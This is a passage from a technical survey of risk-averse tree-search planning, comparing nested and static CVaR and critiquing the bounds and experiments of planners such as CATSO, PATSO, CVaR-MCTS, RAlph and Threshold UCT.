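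The bonus makes the search return to actions it has rarely tried, which may now be better because the agent has since found better ways to continue. With C = 2 and two actions whose CVaRs differ by 1, the bonus alone would make the search try the worse action about 280 times in 10,000 visits.

After each rollout, the planner updates the value of every state on the path:

V(s) = sum over actions of (N(s, a) / N(s)) × CVaR(s, a)

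A state's value is the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by visits. These CVaRs come from the stored counts, without the random draw. If the search has made 80 visits to an action with a CVaR of 10 and 20 visits to one with a CVaR of −50, the state's value is −2, although the agent could get 10 by always choosing the first. This value stays too low until the second action's share of the visits has shrunk. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the action at the root with the highest CVaR in its stored distribution, without a draw or a bonus.

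Each sample keeps the value that V(s′) had when the planner recorded it, even if the planner later revises V(s′) upward. Early mistakes can therefore stay in the tail, as the crashes did in the lane-change example.

PATSO also stores only returns that the search has found, so its random draws show no risk in the dangerous action until that action has failed at least once. CATSO with a fixed grid can overstate the risk, because each counter starts at 1 whether or not the return ever occurs. On the grid from −90 to 10, an action that has returned 10 in all of 10,000 visits still has an estimated CVaR of about 0 at α = 0.05. After 100,000 such visits, the estimate is 9. The starting counts provide crude caution about unseen failures, but the amount depends on the grid the designer chose.

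### Static and nested CVaR

Each state in the tree passes a single number upward, and that number is already an average of CVaRs. The action above it then takes a CVaR of those numbers. Repeated at every level, this gives the nested CVaR, which Trinh and colleagues define by

Q(s, a) = CVaR of ( r + γ V(s′) ), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a)

Static CVaR instead adds up the rewards of each episode, then averages the worst α share of the totals. Both measures equal the ordinary mean at α = 1, but they can differ widely for α between 0 and 1.

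Suppose an agent must take two independent steps, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. Let α = 0.1, with no discounting. The totals for static CVaR are as follows.

| Total | Probability | Share of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.81 | none |

The static CVaR is (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × (−1)) / 0.1 = −1.1. The nested calculation starts with the second step. The worst 10% of that step is a loss of 1, so just before it the agent's position is worth −1, whatever happened earlier. At the start, the agent therefore faces −2 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, which gives a nested CVaR of −2. A nested planner would accept a certain loss of 1.5 in place of the two steps, while a static planner would refuse it.

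The nested value here equals an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100. The gap between nested and static CVaR can become extreme with more steps. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider stages that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, each stage lowers the nested CVaR by 1. Ten stages have a mean of 8 and a static CVaR of about 4.3, but a nested CVaR of −10, an outcome with a probability of 1 in ten billion.

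However, nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR when a path has many small hazards that can each end the episode. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, there is a reward of 1 at the end of a path, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode with nothing. Nested CVaR is calculated one step at a time. At α = 0.1, the 5% chance makes up half of the tail, so each step halves the nested value, which is 0.25 for a path of two steps. Static CVaR is calculated over the whole path, where the chance of failure accumulates to 9.75%. This makes up nearly all of the worst 10%, so the static value is only 0.025.

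#### The case for nesting

The main argument for nesting is time consistency. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives the usual definition: if one outcome is less risky than another in every state the agent could be in at the next stage, it should also count as less risky now. An agent whose risk measure lacks this property may abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

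*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small example at α = 0.1. A path pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. From the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second choice. The gamble averages 0.7, so planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7, while planning to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. But if the agent reaches the second choice and applies α = 0.1 again, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it takes the 0.

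A static planner can keep to its plan by changing α along the way. In the example, α has to rise from 0.1 to 1 at the second choice, so that the agent judges the gamble by its mean. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) calls a similar pattern irrational, citing a portfolio problem in which a risk-averse investor becomes indifferent to risk partway through. Whether it is irrational depends on what the agent wants. If the agent cares about the worst 10% of whole episodes and is already in one of them, it should maximize its average return over the rest of the episode.

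Nesting is also easier to compute. According to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), static risk measures in general have no dynamic-programming equation, the step-by-step recursion that lets a planner work backward from the end. CVaR does have one, but *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that its risk level changes with chance events. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out, the best static policy can therefore depend on both the current state and what has happened so far, so algorithms for it have to enlarge the state. Tree search can still optimize static CVaR, and RA-BAMCP does so by treating the problem as a game against an adversary.

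A designer who wants time consistency has many risk measures to choose from, and needs some other reason to prefer nested CVaR, which takes CVaR at every step, with a constant α. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, one can construct step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time consistent.

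#### The case for the whole episode

A designer can interpret static CVaR simply, for example as the average outcome of the worst 5% of trips. Nested CVaR has no such simple interpretation. In a second version of the two-choice example, Gagne and Dayan add a chain of unlikely events after the second choice that can end in a loss of 5. The probability of this loss, measured from the start, is about 1 in 10,000. The nested planner at α = 0.1 takes a certain loss of 4 to avoid it, even though it hardly affects the static value.

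Their gridworld shows a weakness in each planner. The agent starts near the top of a grid with a pit along the bottom, and each move may push it downward. It gets 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left and loses 15 for falling in. At α = 0.18, the nested planner quits immediately. The static planner heads right from every square, including squares beside the pit where it would have quit if it had started there. It therefore takes more risk after a bad start, which few people would want from a self-driving car.

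Nested CVaR also depends on how finely the designer divides time. Splitting one risky step into several smaller ones makes the planner apply α more often, which can change the value even if the distribution of the total stays the same. A car that replans ten times a second would therefore need a different α to drive as cautiously as one that replans once a second.

A nested planner is easier to program than a static one, but it may need far more rollouts before its values are meaningful, which is another concern when the budget is limited. At α = 0.05, static CVaR uses the worst 1 in 20 rollouts of an action. With two levels of nesting, the value can depend on 1 rollout in 400, and with three levels, on 1 in 8,000. An agent with 10,000 rollouts of an action would have about 500 observations for the static estimate and perhaps one for a nested estimate over three uncertain steps.

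### What the error bound guarantees

For n rollouts, Trinh and colleagues prove a bound on the average error of the root's estimated value:

E | estimated V − true nested V | ≤ C′ / √n

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the tree has a fixed depth, each action has finitely many possible next states, and every state has a single best action. It also assumes that the estimates at the bottom of the tree, where ordinary rollouts take over, improve at the same rate.

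The constant C′ may be enormous, and the theorem does not give its size. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, are more explicit about how a similar bound grows with depth. They adapt three existing planners to nested CVaR for problems in which the agent has only noisy observations of the state. For sparse sampling, which examines a fixed number of random successors for each action, one factor in the error bound is

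D + (D − 1)/α + (D − 2)/α² + … + 1/α^(D−1)

where D is the number of steps left. For three steps, the factor is 6 at α = 1 and 443 at α = 0.05. For seven steps, it is 28 and about 71 million. Actual errors may be much smaller than such bounds, but the powers of 1/α reflect the same problem of tails within tails.

Approximate storage adds bias. Trinh and colleagues show that the error from CATSO's grid is at most on the order of Δ/α, where Δ is the grid spacing. This bound is pessimistic when the grid covers all the returns, because rounding moves each sample by at most half a grid step and so cannot move the CVaR at one level by more than that. A fine grid should therefore do little harm.

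Merging particles in PATSO is more worrying. Trinh and colleagues warn that careless merging can distort the lower tail. Suppose an action has 100 samples, of which two are −20, eight are −10 and the rest are 10. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −14. If PATSO merges the particles at −20 and −10, the ten lowest samples all become −12 and the CVaR rises to −12. Replacing outcomes with their average never lowers the CVaR, so merging can make an action look safer but never riskier. A designer could prevent this by never merging the lowest particles.

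There are also gaps between the theorem and the planners that an agent would run:

- The exact bound covers a fixed grid and uncapped particles. In the experiments, CATSO used a grid that stretched to fit the returns, and PATSO used capped particles.
- Parts of the proof rest on assumptions that the paper does not establish. For CATSO, one is a bound on how often the random draws underrate the best action. For PATSO, some lemmas treat an action's returns as independent draws from a fixed distribution, although returns inside a tree drift.
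- The theorem limits the error in the root's value, while the agent acts on the ranking of the root's actions. Trinh and colleagues call the gap between the true and estimated values "simple regret", a term that usually refers to how much worse the chosen action is than the best one.

The third gap matters most for an agent that has to act. A planner can estimate the root's value accurately and still choose a poor action, which seems to have happened in the experiments.

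### Experiments on five small problems

Trinh and colleagues compared CATSO and PATSO with UCT and two of its variants, MaxUCT and PowerUCT, which all optimize for a high mean. They ran each planner with 50 random seeds and between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, depending on the problem, then tested its recommendation in 200 further rollouts. The table gives the results at the largest budget. Catastrophe counts are averages per 200 rollouts, and a higher CVaR is better.

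| Problem | α | Catastrophes: mean-seeking | Catastrophes: CATSO | Catastrophes: PATSO | CVaR: mean-seeking | CVaR: CATSO | CVaR: PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 0.25 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | 7.7 to 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −13.3 to −14.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | 21 to 23 | 2.0 | 8.5 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
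| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | 60 to 62 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.13 to −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

In Risky Treasure, the agent can take a safe reward of 2 or enter a risky branch, where it sees a noisy hint and then gives up or proceeds. If it gives up, it loses 1. If it proceeds, it gains 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 with probability 0.6. The mean-seeking planners failed in about 120 of the 200 rollouts, while CATSO and PATSO took the safe reward every time.

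The cautious planners avoided losses but gave up almost all of the average return. An agent that always proceeds averages 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194, so they gave up 192 per episode to avoid a 60% chance of losing 10, or 320 for each loss avoided. The choice follows from their objective, since the safe 2 has the better CVaR at any α below about 0.61, but it is hard to imagine a person making it unless a loss of 10 meant ruin. Trinh and colleagues report that the mean-seeking planners "remain competitive on expected return", which understates a difference of 194 to 2. Their full results table has no column for average return, so it does not show how much the cautious planners gave up in the other problems.

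The published road costs for Autonomous Vehicle suggest roughly which routes the planners took. The agent crosses a road network in up to seven moves. A lane always costs 4. A street costs 2, 3 or 5, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Seven lanes therefore cost 28, close to PATSO's result. Seven streets cost 23.8 on average and about 31 in the worst 5% of trips, close to the results of the other four planners. If those were the routes, PATSO raised the average cost by about 4 per trip and lowered the cost in the worst 5% by about 3.

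CATSO had the smallest value error of the planners on this problem, 1.43, but as many catastrophes as MaxUCT, 3.36 per 200 rollouts. PATSO had no catastrophes, with a value error of 5.06. The catastrophe counts are weak evidence on their own because an average of 3.36 could come from about two of the 50 seeds. A catastrophe here means incurring the largest cost on a high-risk stretch of road, which happens 40% of the time, so a route with one such stretch would produce about 80 catastrophes in 200 rollouts. The CVaR figures are better evidence that PATSO chose safer routes.

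The same pattern appears in the Betting Game, where the agent repeatedly stakes part of its money. PATSO had the smaller value error there but went bankrupt four times as often as CATSO. In the Guarded Maze, CATSO had the smaller error and received the guard's severe penalty more often. The two planners differed in their catastrophe counts in three problems, and each time the planner with the more accurate value estimate had more catastrophes. Three cases don't establish a rule, but they are a good reason to judge a planner by the actions it recommends.

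Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of risk measure. CATSO and PATSO plan with nested CVaR, while Trinh and colleagues evaluate the resulting returns with static CVaR. At α = 0.05, the seven streets have a nested cost of 35, because the worst 5% of each step costs 5, and a static cost of about 31. The seven lanes cost 28, which is better under both measures. But a planner using nested CVaR would choose a route that always costs 32 over the streets, even though the streets are better under static CVaR.

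The choice of baselines also limits what the results can show. All three were risk-neutral, so the comparison mainly confirms that planners designed to optimise CVaR achieve a better CVaR than planners that ignore it. A comparison with another risk-averse planner, such as CVaR-MCTS, which maximises reward under a limit on the CVaR of cost, would better test the value of storing distributions in this way. So would a comparison with a simple planner that searches by the mean and uses CVaR only for its final choice.

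For each problem, Trinh and colleagues also tuned α, the constant C and the size of the grid in runs with ten seeds, choosing α from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. But α represents how much the designer fears bad outcomes, so a designer would normally fix it before tuning the other settings. The results don't show how the planners would perform at an α chosen for safety.

Finally, the dangers in these problems are common. Treasure hunters who proceed fail 60% of the time, and even the gusts in Risky Shortcut, which can blow the agent off a cliff, occur with probability 0.02 on each visit to a windy square. A search that made 10,000 such visits would encounter about 200 falls. The experiments therefore test whether a planner makes good use of failures it has already encountered many times, but not how it handles an action that fails once in 1,000 attempts, where the search may have to choose before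 encountering any failures.

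## Maximising reward under a limit on risk

In the Risky Treasure problem, CATSO and PATSO gave up an average of 192 per episode to avoid a 60% chance of losing 10. A designer who can accept a loss of 10 would not want that. The designer can instead set a limit on risk and have the agent look for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. Once a policy is within the limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing risk further.

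Under such a limit, the agent should first work out which actions are admissible. How much computation this takes depends on how close each action is to the limit. Suppose the limit on failure probability is 1%. If an action fails 20% of the time, 20 rollouts will contain about four failures, which an action within the limit would almost never produce. The agent can drop the action, however high its reward. An action that fails 0.9% of the time is admissible, but the agent needs about 36,000 rollouts to reduce the standard error of its estimate to half the distance to the limit.

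### Limits and prices

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step, separate from the reward. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ limit

If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost equals the failure probability. Otherwise, a limit on expected cost may permit rare disasters, since a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001 has the same expectation as a certain cost of 1. To guard against such disasters, a designer can instead limit the CVaR of the total cost, which here is the average over the worst α share of outcomes, those with the highest costs.

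The best policy under a limit on risk may choose randomly between actions. Suppose a safe action returns 5 and never fails, while a risky one returns 10 on average and fails with probability 0.04. If the probability of failure must not exceed 0.01, the agent can take the risky action a quarter of the time and average 6.25. If it always had to take the same action, it would have to take the safe one and would get only 5.

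A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (risk − limit)

and raises λ when the risk is above the limit or lowers it when the risk is below. In the example, the risky action scores 10 − 0.04λ, apart from a constant, and the safe one scores 5. Below a price of 125 the agent always takes the risky action, and above it never does. At exactly 125 it is indifferent, so even the correct price does not give the agent the one-in-four mixture.

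### CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) penalises the CVaR of the total cost up to the planning horizon. Its first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, stores a penalty weight λ and a remaining risk allowance B at every state in the tree. Each iteration follows the usual steps of MCTS, except that the search takes the action with the highest score U(s, a) in each state and records cost as well as reward. On the way back up the tree, it updates the average return Q and the estimated CVaR of each action on the path, then the penalty weight and allowance in each state.

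The score is

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β_R b − λ ( CVaR(s, a) + β_C b − B ), where b = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) )

and the constants β_R and β_C set the size of the two exploration terms. The updates are

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR − B)) and B ← B − CVaR(s, a)

where η is a small step size. With λ = 0.5, η = 0.1, an allowance of 4 and an estimated CVaR of 6, the price rises to 0.7.

The allowance is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the search compares actions and affects the choice only through the price. Its update formula is also hard to take literally, because with an allowance of 4 and a CVaR of 0.5, eight updates of the same state would use up the allowance before the agent has acted. In one proof, Zhang and colleagues treat the allowance as depending only on the costs between the root and the state, which makes more sense.

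The two exploration terms have opposite signs and sum to (β_R − λβ_C) b, where b is larger for actions with fewer visits. Like UCT, the search favours rarely tried actions when λβ_C is smaller than β_R, but it avoids them when λβ_C is larger. For example, if a state has 100 visits, 80 to one action and 20 to another, and β_R and β_C are both √2, then at λ = 0.5 the terms add 0.17 to the first action's score and 0.33 to the second's. At λ = 2, they subtract 0.34 and 0.66.

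A high weight on risk can therefore stop the search from correcting a mistake. If the second action looked bad because of one unlucky rollout, the search may not try it again, and its penalty then grows as the search visits the state's other actions, reaching 0.94 after 10,000 visits. Since simulated failures harm nobody, it would be better to explore optimistically and be cautious only in the final choice.

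This also undermines the proof that CVaR-MCTS loses little reward while it searches. Zhang and colleagues bound the total shortfall over T rollouts by a constant times √(T ln T), but one step of the proof replaces the penalty on the best action with a multiple of the exploration term for a worse one. That step fails if the best action has few visits. The shortfall also counts only reward, so a search that ignored the risk limit could have a very small shortfall.

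Penalising CVaR can also produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose a failure counts as a loss of 1, the limit on CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.5, and the risky action, which still returns 10 on average, now fails 20% of the time. Its CVaR is 1, because failures fill the whole tail. If the agent takes it half the time and the safe action otherwise, 10% of episodes fail and the CVaR is still 1. To stay within the limit, the agent can take the risky action at most 12.5% of the time. But for every penalty weight λ, the best policy is to take it always or never. Zhang and colleagues prove that λ converges to its best value, but this does not ensure that the policy stays within the limit.

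Their second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin for estimates based on few visits. (It is not the planner of the same name that stores returns as bell curves.) The margin comes from the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one into the other. W-MCTS allows for every distribution within ε₀/√N(s) of the observed one and replaces the estimated CVaR with

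CVaR(s, a) + (1/α) × ε₀ / √N(s)

The factor 1/α arises because the CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.05, raising each of those outcomes by 1 adds 1 to the CVaR but moves the whole distribution by only 0.05 on average, so each unit of distance can add 20 to the CVaR. With ε₀ = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 after 100 visits and 0.02 after 10,000.

N(s) counts visits to the state, so all actions in that state get the same margin. Like the allowance, the margin cancels when the search compares actions. W-MCTS and CVaR-MCTS therefore choose the same action if they have the same estimates and the same Lagrange multiplier, and the margin can affect the choice only if it is also used to update the multiplier. In their proof about lost reward, Zhang and colleagues use N(s, a) instead, which would penalise rarely tried actions.

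The guarantee for W-MCTS is that if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, the true CVaR is also within the limit with probability at least 1 − 2/T² − 2 exp(−2ε₀²). With ε₀ = 0.1 this bound is negative, so the guarantee is trivially true. A 95% guarantee requires ε₀ of about 1.36, and at α = 0.05 the margin then stays above 0.1 until the state has had about 74,000 visits.

### What the guarantee for CVaR-MCTS costs

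For CVaR-MCTS, Zhang and colleagues state how many visits each state in the tree needs. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true one exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

N ≥ (2β_C² / α²) × ln(2K/δ) / ε²

visits, where K is the number of constraints and β_C² = 2. For α = 0.05, one constraint, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is

(4 / 0.0025) × ln(40) / 0.01 ≈ 590,000

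In a driving problem with five actions, the states that follow the first action would need about 3 million rollouts in total, even if each action led to only one state.

Planners have far smaller budgets. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 268 to 1,041 simulations per decision for its algorithm. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) used 25 to 100 for theirs in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many rollouts per decision CVaR-MCTS used in their experiments.

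The bound is loose, since the inequality in its proof requires only a quarter as many visits, about 148,000. The older bound for returns within known limits requires about 105,000. For an action that incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.025 and no cost otherwise, the large-sample formula gives about 3,700, which is still several times as many as these planners use for a whole decision.

The bound also treats the horizon strangely. Its proof divides the total cost by the number of steps to keep it between 0 and 1, so over 20 steps an error of 0.1 in the scaled cost is an error of 2 in the total. To keep the error in the total to 0.1, the agent would need 400 times as many visits, or about 236 million. The proof also uses N for both the number of rollouts and the number of steps in a rollout, sets it equal to the horizon H, and ends with a minimum value for H. But longer rollouts cannot replace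 more rollouts, because each one gives only a single observation of the total cost.

### The driving experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested both algorithms on a grid where each hazardous square had a cost of 1, with a horizon of 25 steps. Both brought the CVaR at α = 0.1 below the limit of 5 within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary MCTS did not. They then compared seven methods in four simulated traffic settings, with 30 runs each. A crash had a cost of 1, and other penalties were smaller. The highway results were as follows.

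| Method | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| TRPO-Lagrange | 0.342 | 0.651 | 0.739 |
| CPPO | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.788 |

The order was the same in the other three settings. The intersection was the hardest setting for W-MCTS, which had a reward of 0.807 and a CVaR of 0.270 there.

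These results hardly test the constrained problem, though they look impressive. Average reward and average cost add up to between 0.97 and 1.01 in all 28 combinations of method and setting, so the method with the most reward always had the lowest cost too. A limit on risk matters when the agent has to give up reward to respect it. Oddly, ordinary MCTS got half as much reward as W-MCTS, even though it optimises only for reward.

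It is unclear whether any method stayed within the limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.2 times the horizon, or 4 for 20 steps. If the table reports total costs, every method was far below the limit, including ordinary MCTS, but if it reports averages per step, the limit is 0.2 and every method exceeded it. The tails were also mild. Each highway CVaR is within 0.01 of the value for a normal distribution with the same mean and the reported standard deviation, so the experiment does not show how the algorithms perform when rare disasters are possible.

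### RAlph and mixed actions

Brázdil and colleagues limit the probability of reaching a failure state. Their algorithm, RAlph, learns a predictor from simulated episodes, which estimates the future reward, the failure probability and the most promising actions for each state. To make a decision, RAlph proceeds as follows:

1. It grows a tree with a version of UCT that favours high reward and the predictor's preferred actions. When it reaches a new state, it uses the predictor instead of running a rollout.
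2. It solves a linear program over the tree. The unknowns are the probabilities of each action at each point, and the program finds the values that give the highest expected reward while keeping the predicted failure probability within the limit.
3. It draws an action from the resulting probabilities at the root.
4. It sees what happens and adjusts the limit for the rest of the episode.

In a small example from the paper, action a brings a reward of 1 and then leads with equal probability to failure or back to the start, where the predicted risk is 0.4. Action b brings no reward and leads to a state with a predicted risk of 0.1. If x is the probability of taking action a, the total risk is 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x). Under a limit of 0.6, x can be at most 5/6, so RAlph takes action a with that probability.

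The adjustment in the fourth step accounts for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent takes action a with certainty under the same limit of 0.6. It fails immediately with probability 0.5. If it survives, its later risk must be at most 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Sometimes the linear program has no solution, either because every policy is too risky or because the predictions overestimate the risk. RAlph then raises the limit to the lowest risk it can find in the tree and solves the program again. The agent can therefore always act, but it may exceed the limit the designer set.

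Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier algorithm that uses a similar linear program but does not learn. In the Hallway problems, a robot collects gold in a maze where each trap has a small chance of destroying it. In the random walk, the agent chooses between safer and riskier bets. The table gives results over 1,000 episodes.

| Problem | States | Limit | Simulations per decision | RAMCP: failures | RAMCP: average reward | RAlph: failures | RAlph: average reward |
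|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 10% | 25 | 8.2% | 30.8 | 9.4% | 46.8 |
| Hallway 3 | 1,136 | 10% | 100 | 64.9% | 93.2 | 0.1% | 281.7 |
| Hallway 4 | 6.6 million | 10% | 50 | timed out | timed out | 6.2% | 1,311 |
| Random walk | 50 | 5% | 50 | 23.4% | 17.8 | 3.5% | 23.3 |

Giving RAMCP 500 simulations in Hallway 3 reduced its failure rate only to 41%. RAlph needed training first, which took nearly 14 minutes on 23 processor threads for Hallway 4. Even with training included, RAlph expanded about a third as many tree nodes as RAMCP in Hallway 3.

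In Hallway 2, RAlph earned more reward but failed more often when the limit on risk was looser. It averaged 61.0 with no failures when the limit was zero, 65.8 with 7.5% failures when it was 10%, and 70.1 with 13.6% failures when there was no limit. A designer can use these figures to decide how much risk the extra reward is worth.

RAlph's adjustment of the limit can still permit too much risk, because it assumes that the agent would have taken as little risk as possible in the outcomes that did not occur. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and in each the agent can choose between no risk and a 20% risk. Under an overall limit of 10%, RAlph would allow the 20% risk in whichever state the agent reached, because the agent could have taken no risk in the other. The overall risk would then be 20%. RAlph stayed within its limits in the reported experiments, but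 the adjustment does not guarantee this.

### Storing the whole trade-off

Threshold UCT avoids this by dividing the risk among the possible outcomes before it knows which one will occur. In the last example, it could allow a 20% risk in one state and none in the other. The algorithm, by Kurečka and colleagues, limits expected cost. For each action, it stores a Pareto curve, which gives the highest expected reward at each level of expected cost. Combining the safe and risky actions from the first example gives a line from a reward of 5 at no cost to a reward of 10 at a cost of 0.04. At a limit of 0.01, the agent can read from this line that it should take the risky action one time in four, for an expected reward of 6.25, without having to find a penalty weight for cost.

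While it searches, Threshold UCT adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost. It therefore retries dangerous-looking actions in the simulator, which CVaR-MCTS does not do when its penalty on cost is high. Threshold UCT drops both bonuses when the agent acts. If every action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT with RAMCP and with CC-POMCP, which adjusts a single weight on risk as it searches. They tested thousands of grid and street-map configurations, with 300 runs of each. On the large grids with limits above zero, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80% to 100% of configurations, while RAMCP met it in at most half. Kurečka and colleagues attribute RAMCP's results to its search, which ignores risk until the final linear program, and to an adjustment rule that can let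 the limit grow until it has no effect.

CC-POMCP had the opposite problem. In a model of Manhattan traffic, the agent earned rewards by accepting maintenance requests, and late arrivals counted against the limit. CC-POMCP met the limit more often than Threshold UCT, but only by refusing almost every request, and it earned as little as a tenth of the reward. A search that uses a single penalty weight for risk explores policies that are too cautious or too risky until that weight settles.

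Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the Manhattan configurations. In all the configurations, a statistical test indicated that its expected cost was below the limit plus 0.05. A theorem guarantees that, after enough iterations, the expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen amount, however small, but it does not give the number of iterations required. Storing curves also slows the search. On the small grids, Threshold UCT completed about a third as many simulations as CC-POMCP in the same time.

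### Safety critics trained in advance

Threshold UCT starts each episode with no experience. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) moves most of the computation on risk to a training phase.

An ensemble of neural networks, called a "safety critic", learns to predict the expected future cost of each action. It is trained in an accurate but slow simulator, where the agent can exceed the limit without harming anyone. The training episodes are run with several different penalties on cost, so that the data cover both cautious and risky behaviour.

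When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds the cost so far to the critic's prediction for each action and excludes any action whose total exceeds the limit. The rest of the search is ordinary MCTS, with no penalty on cost to adjust. In Rocksample, where a rover looks for good rocks with a limited number of sensor readings, C-MCTS with 1,024 iterations earned more reward than a planner that adjusts such a penalty and used about a million iterations. The rewards were 13.9 and 13.7 on the smallest map, and 7.1 and 5.3 on a larger one. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the critic, which is worthwhile only if the agent makes many decisions. The cost in Rocksample is also the number of readings, which is much easier to predict than a rare crash.

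If the networks disagree too much about an action, C-MCTS ignores their prediction and keeps the action, so unfamiliar actions count as admissible. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that with a low tolerance for disagreement, the search ignored most predictions and the agent exceeded its limit. With a higher tolerance, the agent stayed within the limit.

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, train a network to predict failure probability instead of cost. If p is the chance that an action fails immediately and p′ is the predicted chance of a later failure, the total is

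p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ scales down the influence of later failures. With p = 0.01, p′ = 0.05 and δ = 1, the total is 0.0595. The search considers only actions whose average total is below a threshold. The threshold starts at the designer's limit, but the search adjusts it at each point in the tree, since a strict limit could leave the agent with no action at all.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

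An agent that applies a risk limit to poor estimates will reject good actions or accept bad ones. Suppose the limit on failure probability is 0.05% and each action gets 1,000 rollouts. A single failure puts the estimate at 0.1%, so the agent accepts an action only if none of its rollouts fails. It would accept an action with a true failure probability of 0.1% about 37% of the time, and reject one with a true probability of 0.02% about 18% of the time. If several dangerous actions have high rewards, the agent is more likely to accept one of them, because only one has to get through its rollouts without a failure.

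A safety margin such as the one in W-MCTS makes the agent accept fewer dangerous actions, but also reject more good ones. Raising the limit when no action meets it, as RAlph does, keeps the agent from getting stuck. However, this doesn't prevent the agent from choosing dangerous actions that look safe, and if the predictor overestimates risk, the agent can abandon a limit it could have met.

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that training corrects underestimates of an action's cost, which are more dangerous than overestimates. If the critic underestimates the cost, the search will try the action in the accurate simulator, and the resulting data will raise the estimate. An overestimate only makes the agent too cautious. The argument holds for common costs, but an action that fails once in 1,000 attempts may go through many rounds of training without a failure that would correct the critic.

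The agent can also use its budget more selectively, because it needs strong evidence of safety only for the action it takes. With ten actions and 10,000 rollouts, it could use 200 on each action to compare rewards, then the other 8,000 on the action with the highest reward. If none of the 8,000 fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on the failure rate, which is below the limit of 0.05%. An action that fails 0.1% of the time would pass this test only about once in 3,000 attempts. However, the test would also reject many acceptable actions, since one that fails 0.02% of the time would have at least one failure in 80% of cases. The agent would then have no budget left to check another action, and would have to take one it already knew was safe, such as braking.

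## Planning when the simulator may be wrong

The 8,000 rollouts without a failure at the end of the last section show only that the action rarely fails in the simulator. Suppose the agent also assigns a 1% probability to a second model of its environment, in which the action fails 20% of the time. The overall probability of failure is then at least 0.2%, four times the limit, no matter how many rollouts of the first model succeed. Some researchers therefore treat reliance on a single model as a separate risk, and spread the agent's rollouts over all the models it still considers possible.

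### What averaging the models hides

Planning with an average of the possible models can fail badly, as a betting game in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) shows. The agent starts with 10 and has six chances to bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, but can't bet more than it has. It wins or loses the amount it bets.

The agent doesn't know its probability of winning, so it starts with a Beta(10/11, 1/11) prior, which has a mean of 10/11. This prior gives about a 65% chance that the agent loses fewer than one bet in 100, and a 7% chance that it loses more than half.

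The first bet loses with probability 1/11. A loss is evidence that the game is a bad one, so the probability of a second loss is 12/22, or 55%, and after five losses the probability of a sixth is 85%. The probability of six straight losses is

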